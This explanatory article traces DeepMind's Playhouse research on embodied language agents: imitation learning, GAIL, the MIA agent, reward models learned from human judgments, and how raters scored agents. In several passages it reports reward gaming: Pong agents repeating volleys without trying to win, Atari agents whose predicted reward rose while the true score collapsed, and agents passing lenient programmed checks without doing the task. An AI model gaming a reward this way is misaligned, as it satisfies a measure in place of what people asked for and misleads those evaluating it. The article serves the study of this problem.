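# Reward models trained on human judgments for embodied language agents: DeepMind's Playhouse research

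## The Playhouse and the problem of scoring open-ended requests

An embodied language agent is a computer program that controls a real or simulated body and takes requests in ordinary language. Between 2020 and 2022, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that published as the Interactive Agents Team built several such agents inside a simulated house, where people could ask them to fetch a toy, build a tower or count the chairs. Unlike in most work on game-playing programs, nobody could write code to decide whether an agent had done what a person asked. So the team had people judge recordings of the agents, trained a neural network called a reward model to predict those judgments, and used its output as the score that the agents learned to raise. Much of the training of chat assistants applies the same idea to text.

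### The simulated house

The first version of the environment, called the Playroom, was a single L-shaped room in the Unity game engine. The software generates a new room for every episode (one recorded interaction). According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the two longest walls measure between 6 and 10 metres, two to four pieces of furniture stand against the walls, and two to six small objects lie on the floor, with another two to six on top of the furniture. There are 23 kinds of small object, including a rubber duck, a hairdryer and a toy helicopter, in ten colours and three sizes. The L shape blocks lines of sight, so a player often has to walk round the corner to see what is there.

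*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced the Playhouse, a home of several connected rooms that can include a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. Its layout and contents change from one episode to the next. The team later trained agents against a reward model in this larger version.

Each player steers a robot avatar and sees the house from its point of view. A person looks around with the mouse, walks with the keyboard, grabs and drops objects, and types into a chat box. The agent has much the same controls, and in the Playhouse it can also rotate, push or pull an object it is holding. It receives a 96-by-72-pixel image and the text of the conversation. From 2021 on, the team gave the agent no privileged information from the simulator, such as which objects were in view, so it had to recognise them from the pixels.

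### Setters and solvers

People and agents use this house to play what the team calls language games. One player, the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question, and the other, the solver, carries it out or answers. To get variety without dictating the wording, the team showed the human setter a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", and often added a modifier such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter then explored the room and made up a request that fitted. The main text of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the number of base prompts as 24, though its appendix lists 17, along with ten modifiers. Some prompts covered movement and handling, and others covered questions about colour, number, location or existence. Setters also had free-form turns. In one, the setter told the solver to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock.

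Paid contractors played both roles, swapping every 30 minutes, and sat apart so that they could communicate only through the game. A Playroom episode lasted at most two minutes, but the setter could end it early with a key press if the solver had succeeded or had no hope of succeeding. Requests could be ambiguous. In one recorded exchange, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane typed a request to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard at the table and lifted it. The team counts the episode as a success because the keyboard fitted the request, even though the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane.

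The Playroom data had 610,608 two-person episodes, with 320,144 different setter utterances. For the Playhouse, the team gathered roughly 310,000 five-minute episodes, each long enough for about four instructions. These episodes total almost three years of play and contain 778,808 different instructions.

### Why a program cannot keep score

A few lines of code can determine who won a game of StarCraft or Go. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the everyday request "to set a cup down near you" as an example of a task that code can't score as easily.

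A programmer could try writing a rule that gives a reward when an object labelled "cup" is within one metre of the setter who made the request. The rule would also have to cover "could you put that mug by me" and every other phrasing, which already requires a program that understands English. A solver could pass the test by standing beside the setter while still holding the cup, or by leaving it on the far side of a wall. The rule should ignore the cup's colour unless the setter asked for the red one. One metre is also an arbitrary reading of "near", which means a different distance for a sofa than for a cup. The programmer could fix each of these problems, but the fixes would apply only to cups. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), DeepMind's public account of the work, gives a similar example: an agent asked to put a ball close to a box could take the request literally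 and drop the ball inside the box.

The team found that even basic scoring programs make mistakes. To track progress, it wrote automatic tests for six simple skills, each with a templated instruction and a programmed check. Scores on naming colours were low, partly because the check did not include every valid answer. A person might call the same object blue, light blue, cyan or sky blue. For lifting, the team had to decide how high an object must be raised, and whether the same height should apply to a table. Correcting the counting check could change the measured score by up to 30%. Errors like these mislead researchers during testing, and an agent trained on such a check would learn to give whatever answers it accepts.

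### Policies, rewards and imitation

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For the Playhouse agents, the policy is a neural network that takes in everything the agent has seen and read so far, written o≤t, and assigns a probability to each possible next action a. The agent samples an action from this distribution, written π(a | o≤t), several times a second.

A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train the agent by trial and error. The agent acts, and the algorithm adds up the rewards that follow, usually giving later ones less weight. It then adjusts the network to make actions that led to larger totals more probable. The rewards can come from any source, but the method needs a great many of them, and it trains the agent to increase them regardless of what they measure.

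Behavioural cloning needs no reward. It trains the policy to predict what people did in recordings. The loss at each moment is −ln π(a | o≤t), where π(a | o≤t) is the probability the policy gave to the action the person took. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training reduces the total loss, so the policy comes to act roughly as the people did, including their hesitations and mistakes. Cloning also treats every moment as equally important, as DeepMind's public account notes, so the moment when the hand closes on the cup counts no more than a step across the carpet.

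A reward model brings people's judgments into reinforcement learning. People judge a limited sample of the agent's behaviour, a network learns to predict their judgments, and the network then scores the agent as often as the algorithm requires. This leaves open what to ask people and how to turn their answers into a number.

### From choices to utilities

One common answer is to show a person two things and ask which is better. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of reading such choices in 1952. It supposes that each option has a hidden score, its utility U, and that people tend to pick the option with the higher one, less reliably when the two are close:

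P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(U(A) − U(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

With equal utilities, the formula gives 50%. If A's utility is higher by 1, it gives 1/(1 + e^−1), so people should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess Elo ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings determining each one's chance of winning. On the usual Elo scale, a utility gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

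The algorithm trains a network on these choices by having it assign a utility to each option. The loss is −ln of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. If the network rates A higher than B by 1 and the person picks A, the loss is 0.31 and a small correction widens the gap between the utilities. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31 and a correction almost three times as strong narrows the gap. Over many pairs, the utilities settle at the values that best predict the choices.

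The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every U changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the model measures options only relative to each other. The formula also assumes that a person can sensibly compare A with B.

### Learning rewards from people before 2020

Before comparisons became common, researchers mostly had a person watch the agent and signal approval or disapproval as it acted. It is hard to decide what this feedback measures. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues trained a controller for a myoelectric prosthesis (an artificial limb that responds to muscle signals) and treated the feedback as reward, the immediate score that the algorithm adds up over time. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, in their 2009 system TAMER, treated it as closer to a value, a judgment of an action that already takes its consequences into account.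 TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action, and the agent picks the action with the best prediction.

James MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a third reading in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They noticed that people's feedback depends on the agent's recent behaviour. A trainer may praise a robot warmly the first time it enters the right room and say nothing the fiftieth time. An algorithm that treats praise as reward would then learn that the room was no longer valuable. MacGlashan's group therefore interpreted feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) writes this as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s and V is the expected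 total under the current policy. Once the agent usually chooses the right room, the advantage of that choice is close to zero, so the trainer's silence is correct feedback.

COACH, the algorithm from MacGlashan's group, puts the human signal directly into the learning step. A +1 makes the recent action more probable, a −1 makes it less probable, and a 0 changes nothing. Because people react late, the algorithm has to estimate which action the signal refers to. The group used a delay of six time steps, or 0.2 seconds, while the later experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of one step, which lasted just over a second. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that a trainer could use COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to navigate and to follow. But COACH learns only while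 someone is watching, which rules it out for tasks that take thousands of hours of practice.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) removed that limit by putting a reward model between the person and the agent. The system runs three processes at once. The agent practises, collecting rewards from the current reward model. Now and then, the system takes two clips of one to two seconds from that practice and asks a person which is better, with the option of calling them equal or impossible to compare. Meanwhile, the reward model trains on all answers so far using the Bradley-Terry formula, with a clip's utility defined as the sum of the rewards the model predicts for its steps, so that judgments of whole clips become rewards for single steps. The system also allows for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, since people make mistakes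 even on easy pairs.

The group tested this on tasks with a known true score, which it hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, results were mixed, and in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level. The results with real human raters come from single runs, and for two of the robot tasks one of the researchers did the rating. The group also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody had a scoring program for, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. They also found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores.

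In one test, the group collected comparisons only at the start of training, and performance suffered badly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play, so its scores were unreliable for anything else.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added imitation. Their agent first learned from an expert's recorded games, then improved by reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The DeepMind team later used the same order of steps in the Playhouse. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons, and exceeded human scores in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved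 the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Most of these comparisons came from a program that consulted the true game score, so the headline results are weaker evidence of how the method performs with human raters. When people made the comparisons, performance was usually similar but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Raters tended to reward moves that looked promising, and the agent could get stuck repeating them. When Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents against them, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

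The last of the precursors used a physical robot arm, so episodes could not be run faster than real time. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people watch a video of the arm and draw a curve under it that rose as the robot got closer to its goal and fell as it got further away. One annotator could cover hundreds of frames a minute. The group found that annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others, but much less on how high to draw the curve, so it trained the reward model on the order of moments within a single episode. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model was trained to score the first frame at least 0.1 above the second. It was also trained to separate frames that showed success from frames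 that did not.

The group used the reward model to score its whole archive of robot recordings, more than 400 hours, and trained policies on that archive without moving the arm. With 894 sketched episodes for lifting a green block and 1,201 for stacking it on a red one, the robot succeeded 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. These figures are rough because each comes from only ten starting positions. In a separate experiment, with a person sketching throughout, the arm learned within eight hours to push a USB key into a port with over 80% success. Early reward models gave high scores to useless behaviour, and correcting them usually took two or three rounds of new sketches. Cabi and colleagues also warn that the method suits tasks where people can easily tell which of two moments is further along, which excludes walking, for example.

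All of these designs keep the judging easy in ways that the Playhouse does not allow. A 1.7-second Atari clip makes sense by itself. A Playhouse instruction takes about 39 seconds on average, as long as some 23 such clips, most of which would show an avatar crossing a room. A rater who has not read the request cannot tell whether walking towards a cup is progress. Longer clips do not help much, because whole episodes differ in house, conversation and task, which leaves a person little basis for preferring one. Cabi's sketches work for longer recordings, but each reward model covers a single task and needs several hundred sketched episodes, while Playhouse setters gave more than 750,000 different instructions. The setter may also answer a question from the solver, change the request or move on to the next one, so what counts as progress can change several times in five minutes.

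## Imitation before feedback, 2020 to 2021

In 2020 the DeepMind team argued that human feedback would be wasted on an agent that could not yet do anything, and that the agent should first learn to behave roughly like a person. They called this starting ability a behavioural prior, meaning that the agent responds in human-like ways to many kinds of request before anyone rewards it. The team trained its 2020 and 2021 agents on recordings of people playing, without using human judgments of the agents' own play.

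### Why a beginner learns little from feedback

Suppose a rater watches each episode and says whether the agent did what the setter asked. An untrained agent presses keys at random, so the answer is almost always no. If all aimless wandering gets the same answer, the ratings give an algorithm no basis for favoring one kind over another.

Information theory puts a number on this. The information that a verdict gives about behaviour cannot exceed the verdict's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the entropy in bits is

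H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The outcome of an attempt has an entropy of about 0.011 bits for an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and about 0.99 bits for one that succeeds 57% of the time, as the best 2020 agent did. A rater would have to judge about 86 episodes of the weaker agent to provide as much information as one verdict on the better agent can.

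Playroom episodes between two people lasted 55 seconds on average, so at one success per 1,000 attempts, a rater would also have to watch about 15 hours of play before seeing the first success. That single positive judgment would cover hundreds of actions without showing which ones mattered. In its 2022 account of the project, DeepMind says that agents without the imitation phase move randomly and speak nonsense, which makes it hard to interact with them and even harder to give them feedback.

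Researchers could ask people which of two failed attempts is better, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips. The team accepted that comparisons could get learning started, but in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* it predicted that progress would stall early and that people would have to judge far more episodes before the agent became tolerable. Comparisons were enough to teach Christiano's simulated robots, which also started untrained. But a rater can see within two seconds which of two robots has moved further, while two clips of an agent bumping into furniture rarely differ in any way relevant to a request for a cup. The prediction therefore seems reasonable for the Playroom, though the earlier results don't support it in general.

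The entropy bound on how much information a verdict can carry also falls when the agent becomes very good. Raters approved 93% of the instruction-following episodes in which a person played the solver, and at that rate a verdict carries at most 0.37 bits. By this argument, imitation only has to make the agent good enough that successes and failures are both common.

### The performance difference lemma

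The team's other argument concerns where an agent spends its time. It uses the performance difference lemma, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) lists among the most basic tools for analysing reinforcement learning algorithms. Let π* be the policy of an expert, here a competent person, and π the policy of the agent. V is the average reward each of them collects, and π*(s) is the share of time that the expert spends in situation s. Q^π(s, a) is the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s and then carries on in its own way. The lemma states that

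V^π* − V^π = Σ_s π*(s) Σ_a [π*(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q^π(s, a)

The gap between expert and agent is a weighted sum over the situations the expert visits, with more weight on those where the expert spends more time. For each situation, the sum includes the difference between the expert's and the agent's probability of choosing each action, multiplied by what that action would be worth to the agent. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) proves this formula for average reward per step. When rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the sum is also multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), but this does not affect the argument.

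Suppose the setter has asked for a cup, and the solver is standing next to the setter with the cup in its hand. Putting it down gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. If a person puts it down with probability 0.9 and the agent with probability 0.1, this situation adds 0.8 to the gap between them, multiplied by the share of time that people spend in it. To close the gap, the agent has to learn to put the cup down. But an untrained agent hardly ever ends up next to the setter with the right cup, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do there. It would already have to behave well to reach the situations where it could learn to behave well, and the team blames this for the long plateau at the start of much reinforcement learning.

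If the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities as the expert in every situation the expert visits, all the differences in the formula are zero and the gap disappears, whatever the reward is. The team could therefore make progress without defining a good interaction, as long as it had recordings of people interacting well. Imitation is not the only route, because an agent could do equally well by acting differently from a person. Matching the expert also brings the agent only to the expert's level, so an agent still needs a reward to avoid human mistakes.

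### The 2020 agent

The agent's network runs 15 times a second. A ResNet, a standard type of image network, first reduces the picture to a grid of 6 by 5 cells and describes each cell with a list of 512 numbers. The agent also turns each word into a list of 512 numbers. It can read up to 16 words from the other player, 16 words of the prompt that only a setter sees, and the last word it wrote.

A multimodal transformer then combines the 30 image cells with the words. Each element can draw information from all the others, so the representation of "duck" can include information from the part of the picture that shows a duck. The team added two blank elements for the transformer to fill with a summary of the scene. These two elements and an average of the others go to an LSTM, a network that carries a running state from one step to the next. The agent needs this memory because a single picture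 does not show what is round the corner.

Smaller networks turn the LSTM's output into probabilities for each kind of action. The agent can move in eight directions, grab, look around, or write one word from a vocabulary of about 550. To aim its gaze, it divides the range of possible mouse movements into nine squares, picks one, and divides that square again, narrowing to a precise movement over five rounds. Separate outputs determine whether the agent acts at all, because people do nothing for most of a recording. The same network plays both roles, acting as the setter whenever it receives a prompt.

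Language was the hardest part to clone. In a typical recording, only about one step in 2,000 contains a message, so movement dominates the training signal. Plain cloning produced very poor language no matter how long training ran. The team spread each message over successive steps, one word at a time, and gave the language loss 50 times the weight of the movement loss. It also added two auxiliary losses, extra training objectives that help the network connect words with its visual input.

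The more important of these, language matching, needs no labels. The algorithm takes a picture from a recording and pairs it once with the instruction from that recording and once with an instruction from another recording. A small classifier, D, estimates the probability that picture and instruction belong together, and the loss is

−[ln D(picture, own instruction) + ln(1 − D(picture, other instruction))]

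A classifier that guesses 0.5 for both the true and the false pair has a loss of 1.39. If it gives the true pair 0.9 and the false pair 0.1, the loss falls to 0.21. Someone asked to lift a red robot usually walks up to it, so the picture tends to show something red near the centre. The network can therefore reduce the loss by learning what "red" and "robot" look like. The loss gives a training signal at every step after the setter has spoken, whereas messages are rare.

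The other auxiliary loss trains the agent to predict whether a named coloured object, such as a yellow duck, is in view. The simulator supplied the correct answers, but only during training. The team thought that people labelling images could supply equivalent information. With both losses, 66% of the coloured objects the agent mentioned as setter were in the room, up from 24%, compared with 87% for people.

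### A reward for looking human

Cloning teaches the agent what to do only in situations that people got into. If it overshoots a table, it may see a view that no recording contains, and its next action is then more likely to be wrong. These errors compound, and in the worst case the lost reward grows with the square of the episode's length, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss.

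Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method, GAIL, that lets an imitator practise in the environment. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a stretch of behaviour came from a person rather than from the agent. The agent then receives the reward

r = −ln(1 − D)

The reward is 0.11 if D is 0.1, 0.69 if D is 0.5, and 2.30 if D is 0.9. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase this reward, while the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour. In theory, training settles when the agent's behaviour has the same distribution as the human recordings and the discriminator does no better than chance at telling them apart.

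In 2020 the DeepMind team trained its project's first learned reward with a version of GAIL, without any human judgments of behaviour. The team treated all recorded human play as positive examples, even when the person failed, and all agent play as negative examples, even when the agent succeeded. The reward therefore measures how human the agent's play looks given the instruction, and favours success only because people usually succeed.

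The discriminator received what the solver had seen and read over roughly the last second, but not the solver's actions. The team used cloning to teach the actions and GAIL to keep the agent in the kinds of situation that people get into. The team also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward one second ahead counted about a fifth as much as an immediate one. That suits a reward for returning to familiar situations, but it gives little credit to actions whose benefits come half a minute later.

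Video contains many accidental differences that a discriminator could exploit, such as the exact shade of a patch of pixels in one recording. To discourage this, the team randomly cropped, rotated and distorted the images. They also trained the discriminator mainly on language matching, giving the loss for telling people from agents only 1% of the weight.

The agent practised with a copy of itself, one acting as setter and the other as solver. Early on, the setter copy often asked for impossible things. The best version of the agent therefore trained with setter-replay in half of its episodes, in which the program recreates a recorded room and repeats the human setter's actions.

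To check whether the discriminator took the instruction into account, the team looked at an episode in which the setter asked the solver to put the white robot on the bed. The solver did so, and the reward rose when it found the robot and again when it put it down. The team then changed the robot's colour in the instruction (to red according to the paper's text, blue according to the figure caption) and ran the discriminator on the same recording. The room contained no robot of that colour, and the reward was much lower. This is a single episode, so it only illustrates the effect. In both versions, the reward was also high at the start, while the solver waited for its instruction, because it is hard to tell an agent from a person when both are standing still.

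A simpler experiment came closer to testing the argument for starting with imitation. The team collected 40,498 episodes in which humans successfully put a named object on the bed, following instructions in a fixed format. A program checked which object ended up there, but the team used it only to score the agents, not to train them. An agent trained with GAIL alone never improved on its random starting point, even with language matching and distorted images. An agent trained with cloning alone learned to put things on the bed but apparently chose them at random. Cloning and GAIL together worked reasonably well, cloning with the auxiliary losses did at least as well, and the combination of all three did best.

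The team concluded that GAIL was better at reshaping a behavioural prior than at building one from nothing. The likely reason is the same one the team had given for human feedback. A discriminator can easily tell random movement from human play, so D stays near zero whatever the agent does, and the reward barely changes. An agent that never picks anything up also never learns that picking up the right object earns a reward. This supports the team's argument about human feedback only indirectly, because the reward came from a discriminator, and human raters might have noticed small improvements that it missed.

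### How often the 2020 agents succeeded

For the full range of requests, the team trained on 549,468 of its 610,608 two-person episodes and held back the rest for validation. It described the whole dataset as about two years of interaction, but the episodes averaged 55 seconds and add up to just over a year. The two-year figure is correct only if it counts the setter's and solver's time separately.

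The table shows how often people judged the agents successful as solvers after watching recordings of them. Each row adds one component to the row above. The last column is the entropy formula applied to the success rate.

| Training | Success rate | Maximum information per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20.1% | 0.72 bits |
| With auxiliary losses | 37.3% | 0.95 bits |
| With GAIL | 46.8% | 1.00 bits |
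| With setter-replay | 57.0% | 0.99 bits |

Human solvers scored above 90%. Cloned agents that could not see, or could not read the instruction, scored below 5%, so the other agents' success was not luck. The best agent scored 59.0% in live play with people, about the same as in this test.

The auxiliary losses brought the largest gain, 17 percentage points, without any practice in the environment. GAIL and setter-replay added about 10 points each. By the entropy argument alone, the team could have started collecting feedback on the plain cloned agent, since a verdict on it could already provide 0.72 bits of information. The lemma gives more reason to continue imitation training first, because a better imitator spends more time in situations where good choices matter. The team also noted that its best agent often came close to succeeding when it failed, which made it a good candidate for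 improvement through feedback.

The two agents trained with GAIL were worse than the others at predicting what people did in held-out recordings but better at carrying out requests, so accuracy at copying was a poor guide to competence. On the automatic tests, the best agent scored 0.79 for lifting an object, compared with 0.93 for people. For counting, it scored only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for people. An agent without vision also scored 0.28, so the best agent had apparently learned which numbers people tend to give, but not how to count.

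Other tests measured how well the agents generalized. The team removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes containing an orange duck from the training data, but kept other ducks and other orange objects. The resulting agent could lift an orange duck on request almost as well as an agent trained on all the data. In another test, an agent trained on one-eighth of the positioning recordings and all the non-positioning recordings was better at positioning objects than an agent trained on all the positioning recordings alone. This generalization matters for the later use of feedback because raters could never cover every combination of object and request.

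Each doubling of the training data raised scores on the automatic tests by about the same amount. The team therefore expected more recordings to close much of the gap with human players.

### MIA: more data and a simpler method

DeepMind tested this expectation in the larger Playhouse with its 2021 agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent). According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the team removed GAIL and every use of privileged simulator data, including the object-in-view loss. MIA learned by cloning the behavior of human solvers, with a contrastive loss that again matched pictures to language and added less than 1% to the training time.

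The team trained on 275,676 of the Playhouse episodes and kept another 34,399 for testing. Together, these episodes contain 2.94 years of play, nearly three times as much as the Playroom recordings when both totals count each episode once. The network kept the same general design, with about 57 million parameters, but processed images in more detail, dividing each into 432 cells instead of 30. It built its messages from a vocabulary of 4,000 word pieces instead of about 550 whole words.

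MIA also controlled its movements differently. It received a new observation 3.75 times a second and responded to each with eight consecutive sets of movement actions, or 30 sets a second. Between observations, it acted for about a quarter of a second without seeing the results. The team found that this helped considerably but could only guess why. Pictures taken further apart differ more, so the network may learn more easily why the right actions differ. The team could also start each recording at any of its first eight frames, which gave more varied training data. MIA may also have learned short routines that the slower part of the network could trigger as needed.

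To find out which parts of MIA's design mattered, the team trained versions that each lacked one part and had people play with them. Success fell clearly without vision, language input, the contrastive loss or the eight-action scheme, and also when the image was again divided into 30 cells. Differences in network size are unlikely to explain this, since the version without the eight-action scheme had 66 million parameters, more than MIA itself, and still did worse.

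The abstract gives MIA a 75% success rate in interactions with non-adversarial people, but the results section gives a rate of over 70%, which it describes as 75% of the human rate. The abstract's 75% appears to be this comparison with human players. If 70% is three-quarters of the human rate, people succeeded about 93% of the time, in line with the Playroom. If MIA had succeeded 75% of the time, people would have had to succeed every time. "Non-adversarial" means that the people setting the tasks behaved as they had during data collection and did not try to trick the agent or look for its weaknesses, so the figure is little guide to how MIA would cope with someone who did.

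MIA's rate is well above the 59% of the best 2020 agent, but the two agents were tested in different environments and judged differently. In 2020, raters judged recordings of the live games, while in 2021 the setters did the judging. For a fairer comparison, the team trained MIA on the old Playroom recordings. It beat the 2020 agent trained by cloning and auxiliary losses by 20% on average across the automatic tests. That agent had averaged about 0.45, so if the 20% is a relative gain, MIA would average about 0.53, slightly below the 0.57 of the best agent with GAIL. If it means 20 percentage points, MIA would average about 0.65, clearly ahead. The comparison shows that MIA's design was better for pure imitation, but not whether GAIL would have improved MIA as well.

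More data and larger networks both helped in live play. The team tried networks with 5 to 121 million parameters and between one-sixteenth and all of the recordings. Larger networks hardly reduced the prediction error on held-out recordings, and the language part soon began to memorise its training examples. Agents did worse with people in every case when training stopped at the lowest held-out error, which is the usual response to memorisation. As with GAIL in 2020, the imitation loss did not reliably show which agent people would prefer.

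MIA tidied rooms and asked clarifying questions, although the researchers had never told it to do either. It could also build on what it knew. The team gave it recordings of people playing with a drum, an object it had never seen, and it needed fewer than 12 hours of them to reach its final level at naming the drum's colour and lifting it. For a new verb, "to clear" a table or shelf, about one hour of demonstrations brought it close to the best possible score. Before that it could not clear a table at all, so its earlier training did not extend to new words by itself. These tests used more imitation and no feedback, so they support the idea that a competent agent can learn new things from little data, but do not show that it would need as little human feedback.

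More imitation would not stop the agent from making human mistakes, because cloning copies those too. When DeepMind (2021) presented MIA to the public, it described the agent's abilities as rudimentary and said it hoped to refine them with human feedback.

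## How people judged the agents, 2020 to 2022

DeepMind trained its imitation agents to predict what people did next, but it wanted agents that did what people asked. The direct way to test this was to have people play with each agent, which took too many hours to repeat for every version. The team therefore made most of its everyday decisions using quicker measures and checked how well these agreed with live play. The checks also mattered for training, because a measure that scores failures as successes would make a bad reward.

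### Predicting what people did

The easiest measure to obtain is the average log-probability, ln π(a | o≤t), that the agent assigns to a person's actions in recordings it did not train on. This is the cloning loss with its sign reversed, and the closer it is to zero, the better the agent predicts people. It requires no play and takes no human time, and the team could follow it throughout training to see when a network began to memorise its examples.

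The weakness of this loss is that every step counts the same. Players in the Playhouse recordings were idle 69% of the time on average. Suppose a recording has 999 idle steps and one step in which the player grabs a cup. Agent A gives each idle step a probability of 0.95 and the grab a probability of 0.9. Agent B gives each idle step 0.96 and the grab 0.1. B's total loss is about 43 and A's is about 51, so B looks better, although it will seldom pick up the cup when it should. In 2020 the team reduced the problem by cutting every run of idle steps down to two, but steps spent walking and looking around still far outnumber the grabs.

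In 2020, log-probabilities ranked the two GAIL agents below the others, while human raters ranked them above. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports the same problem in the Playhouse, where some changes to the network improved the log-probabilities but made the agent worse at its tasks. By 2022 the team had many good agents with log-probabilities close to the best achievable value, so the measure could still be used to identify a bad agent but hardly distinguished between good ones.

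### Six programmed tests

The six automatic tests, which the team called scripted probe tasks, measure what the agent does in a randomly furnished room. The team usually ran an agent through 1,000 episodes of each task. The team also had people play the same tasks but didn't tell them whether they had succeeded. The table gives the rules and the people's scores from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*.

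| Task | Request | Condition for success | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near a named object, piece of furniture or landmark | The agent gets within 1 metre of it in 30 seconds | 0.84 |
| Lift | Lift a named object | The agent raises it above 1 metre without picking up anything else first | 0.93 |
| Position | Put one object near another | The two are within 1 metre of each other at any moment in 2 minutes | 0.65 |
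| Colour | Name the colour of an object | The first answer is on the list of accepted colours | 0.73 |
| Count | Say how many of an object there are | The first answer is the right number, from zero to five | 0.85 |
| Exist | Say whether an object is in the room | The first answer is the right yes or no | 0.80 |

People averaged 0.80, although none of the tasks needs planning or special skill and raters approved more than 90% of the recordings in which people carried out ordinary requests. The team attributed the shortfall to a mismatch between its own definitions and the players' sense of when they had finished. Someone who leaves a ball 1.2 metres from a bed may well think it is near the bed, but the program will mark a failure. The rule for Position can also be too lenient, because the two objects need to be close only for a moment. An agent that merely carried the ball past the bed would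 pass.

Agents can also sometimes succeed on question tasks by guessing, as the blind agent's score in Count had shown. The most frequent answers in Count are zero, one and two. In Exist the program makes "yes" and "no" about equally common, so a cloned agent that could not see scored 0.56. A score on these tasks means little without a blind agent's score for comparison.

In 2020, the team used each agent's average score on the probe tasks to choose which training run to keep and when to stop training. People then judged only the versions that had done best on these programmed tests. In 2022, the team relied on such tests more heavily, training an agent by reinforcement learning directly on the six programmed checks. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this agent did well on the probe tasks but badly with people.

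### Verdicts on recordings

The team had raters watch recordings to make judgments that no program could make. In 2020, it produced the recordings by using setter-replay on held-out episodes and letting the agent play the solver for two minutes. Computers can generate these recordings in large batches and much faster than real time. Raters watched each episode from the solver's point of view, with the text of the conversation, and could skip backwards and forwards.

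The team began with the curve-drawing interface that Cabi and colleagues had used for their robot arm. In the Playroom, drawing curves took too long, and it was hard to keep them consistent across raters and kinds of request. The team therefore asked raters to judge only whether the solver had succeeded. If it had, the rater drew a small spike above a line at the moment of success, and otherwise left the curve below the line.

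The team also trimmed the recordings so that raters would not have to watch irrelevant footage. Each clip started when the setter gave the instruction and lasted no more than 60 seconds, which was enough for over 95% of the human episodes. If the solver typed something, the clip ended five seconds later. Only the first answer to a question counted, so an agent got no credit for correcting itself.

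Raters judged around 10,000 recordings of each agent. At 60 seconds each, these would take about 167 hours to watch at normal speed, but many were shorter and raters could skip ahead. Because the setter's actions are replayed, the method cannot test exchanges in which the setter has to respond, so the team left out requests to hand something over or to do two things in a row. The team found that in rare cases the replayed setter got in the agent's way, for instance by knocking an object that the original solver had not needed. This could only lower the agent's score.

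The team also judged agents as setters. It placed an agent in a room with a solver that did nothing and gave the agent a prompt. Raters then decided whether the agent's instruction fitted both the prompt and what it had seen so far. An agent failed if it asked for a blue teddy bear it had not seen, even if one was behind it. Setting a task without seeing the room was still easier than solving one. The agent without vision succeeded in 17.8% of episodes as a setter and 2.3% as a solver.

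### How far raters agreed

To measure how reliable these verdicts were, the team collected several for some of the episodes. It treated the majority verdict as correct, counted ties as failures, and calculated how often individual verdicts matched the result. For episodes between two people, the main text of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports 87.6% agreement for judgments of solvers and 91.9% for judgments of setters, but a table in its appendix reverses the two figures.

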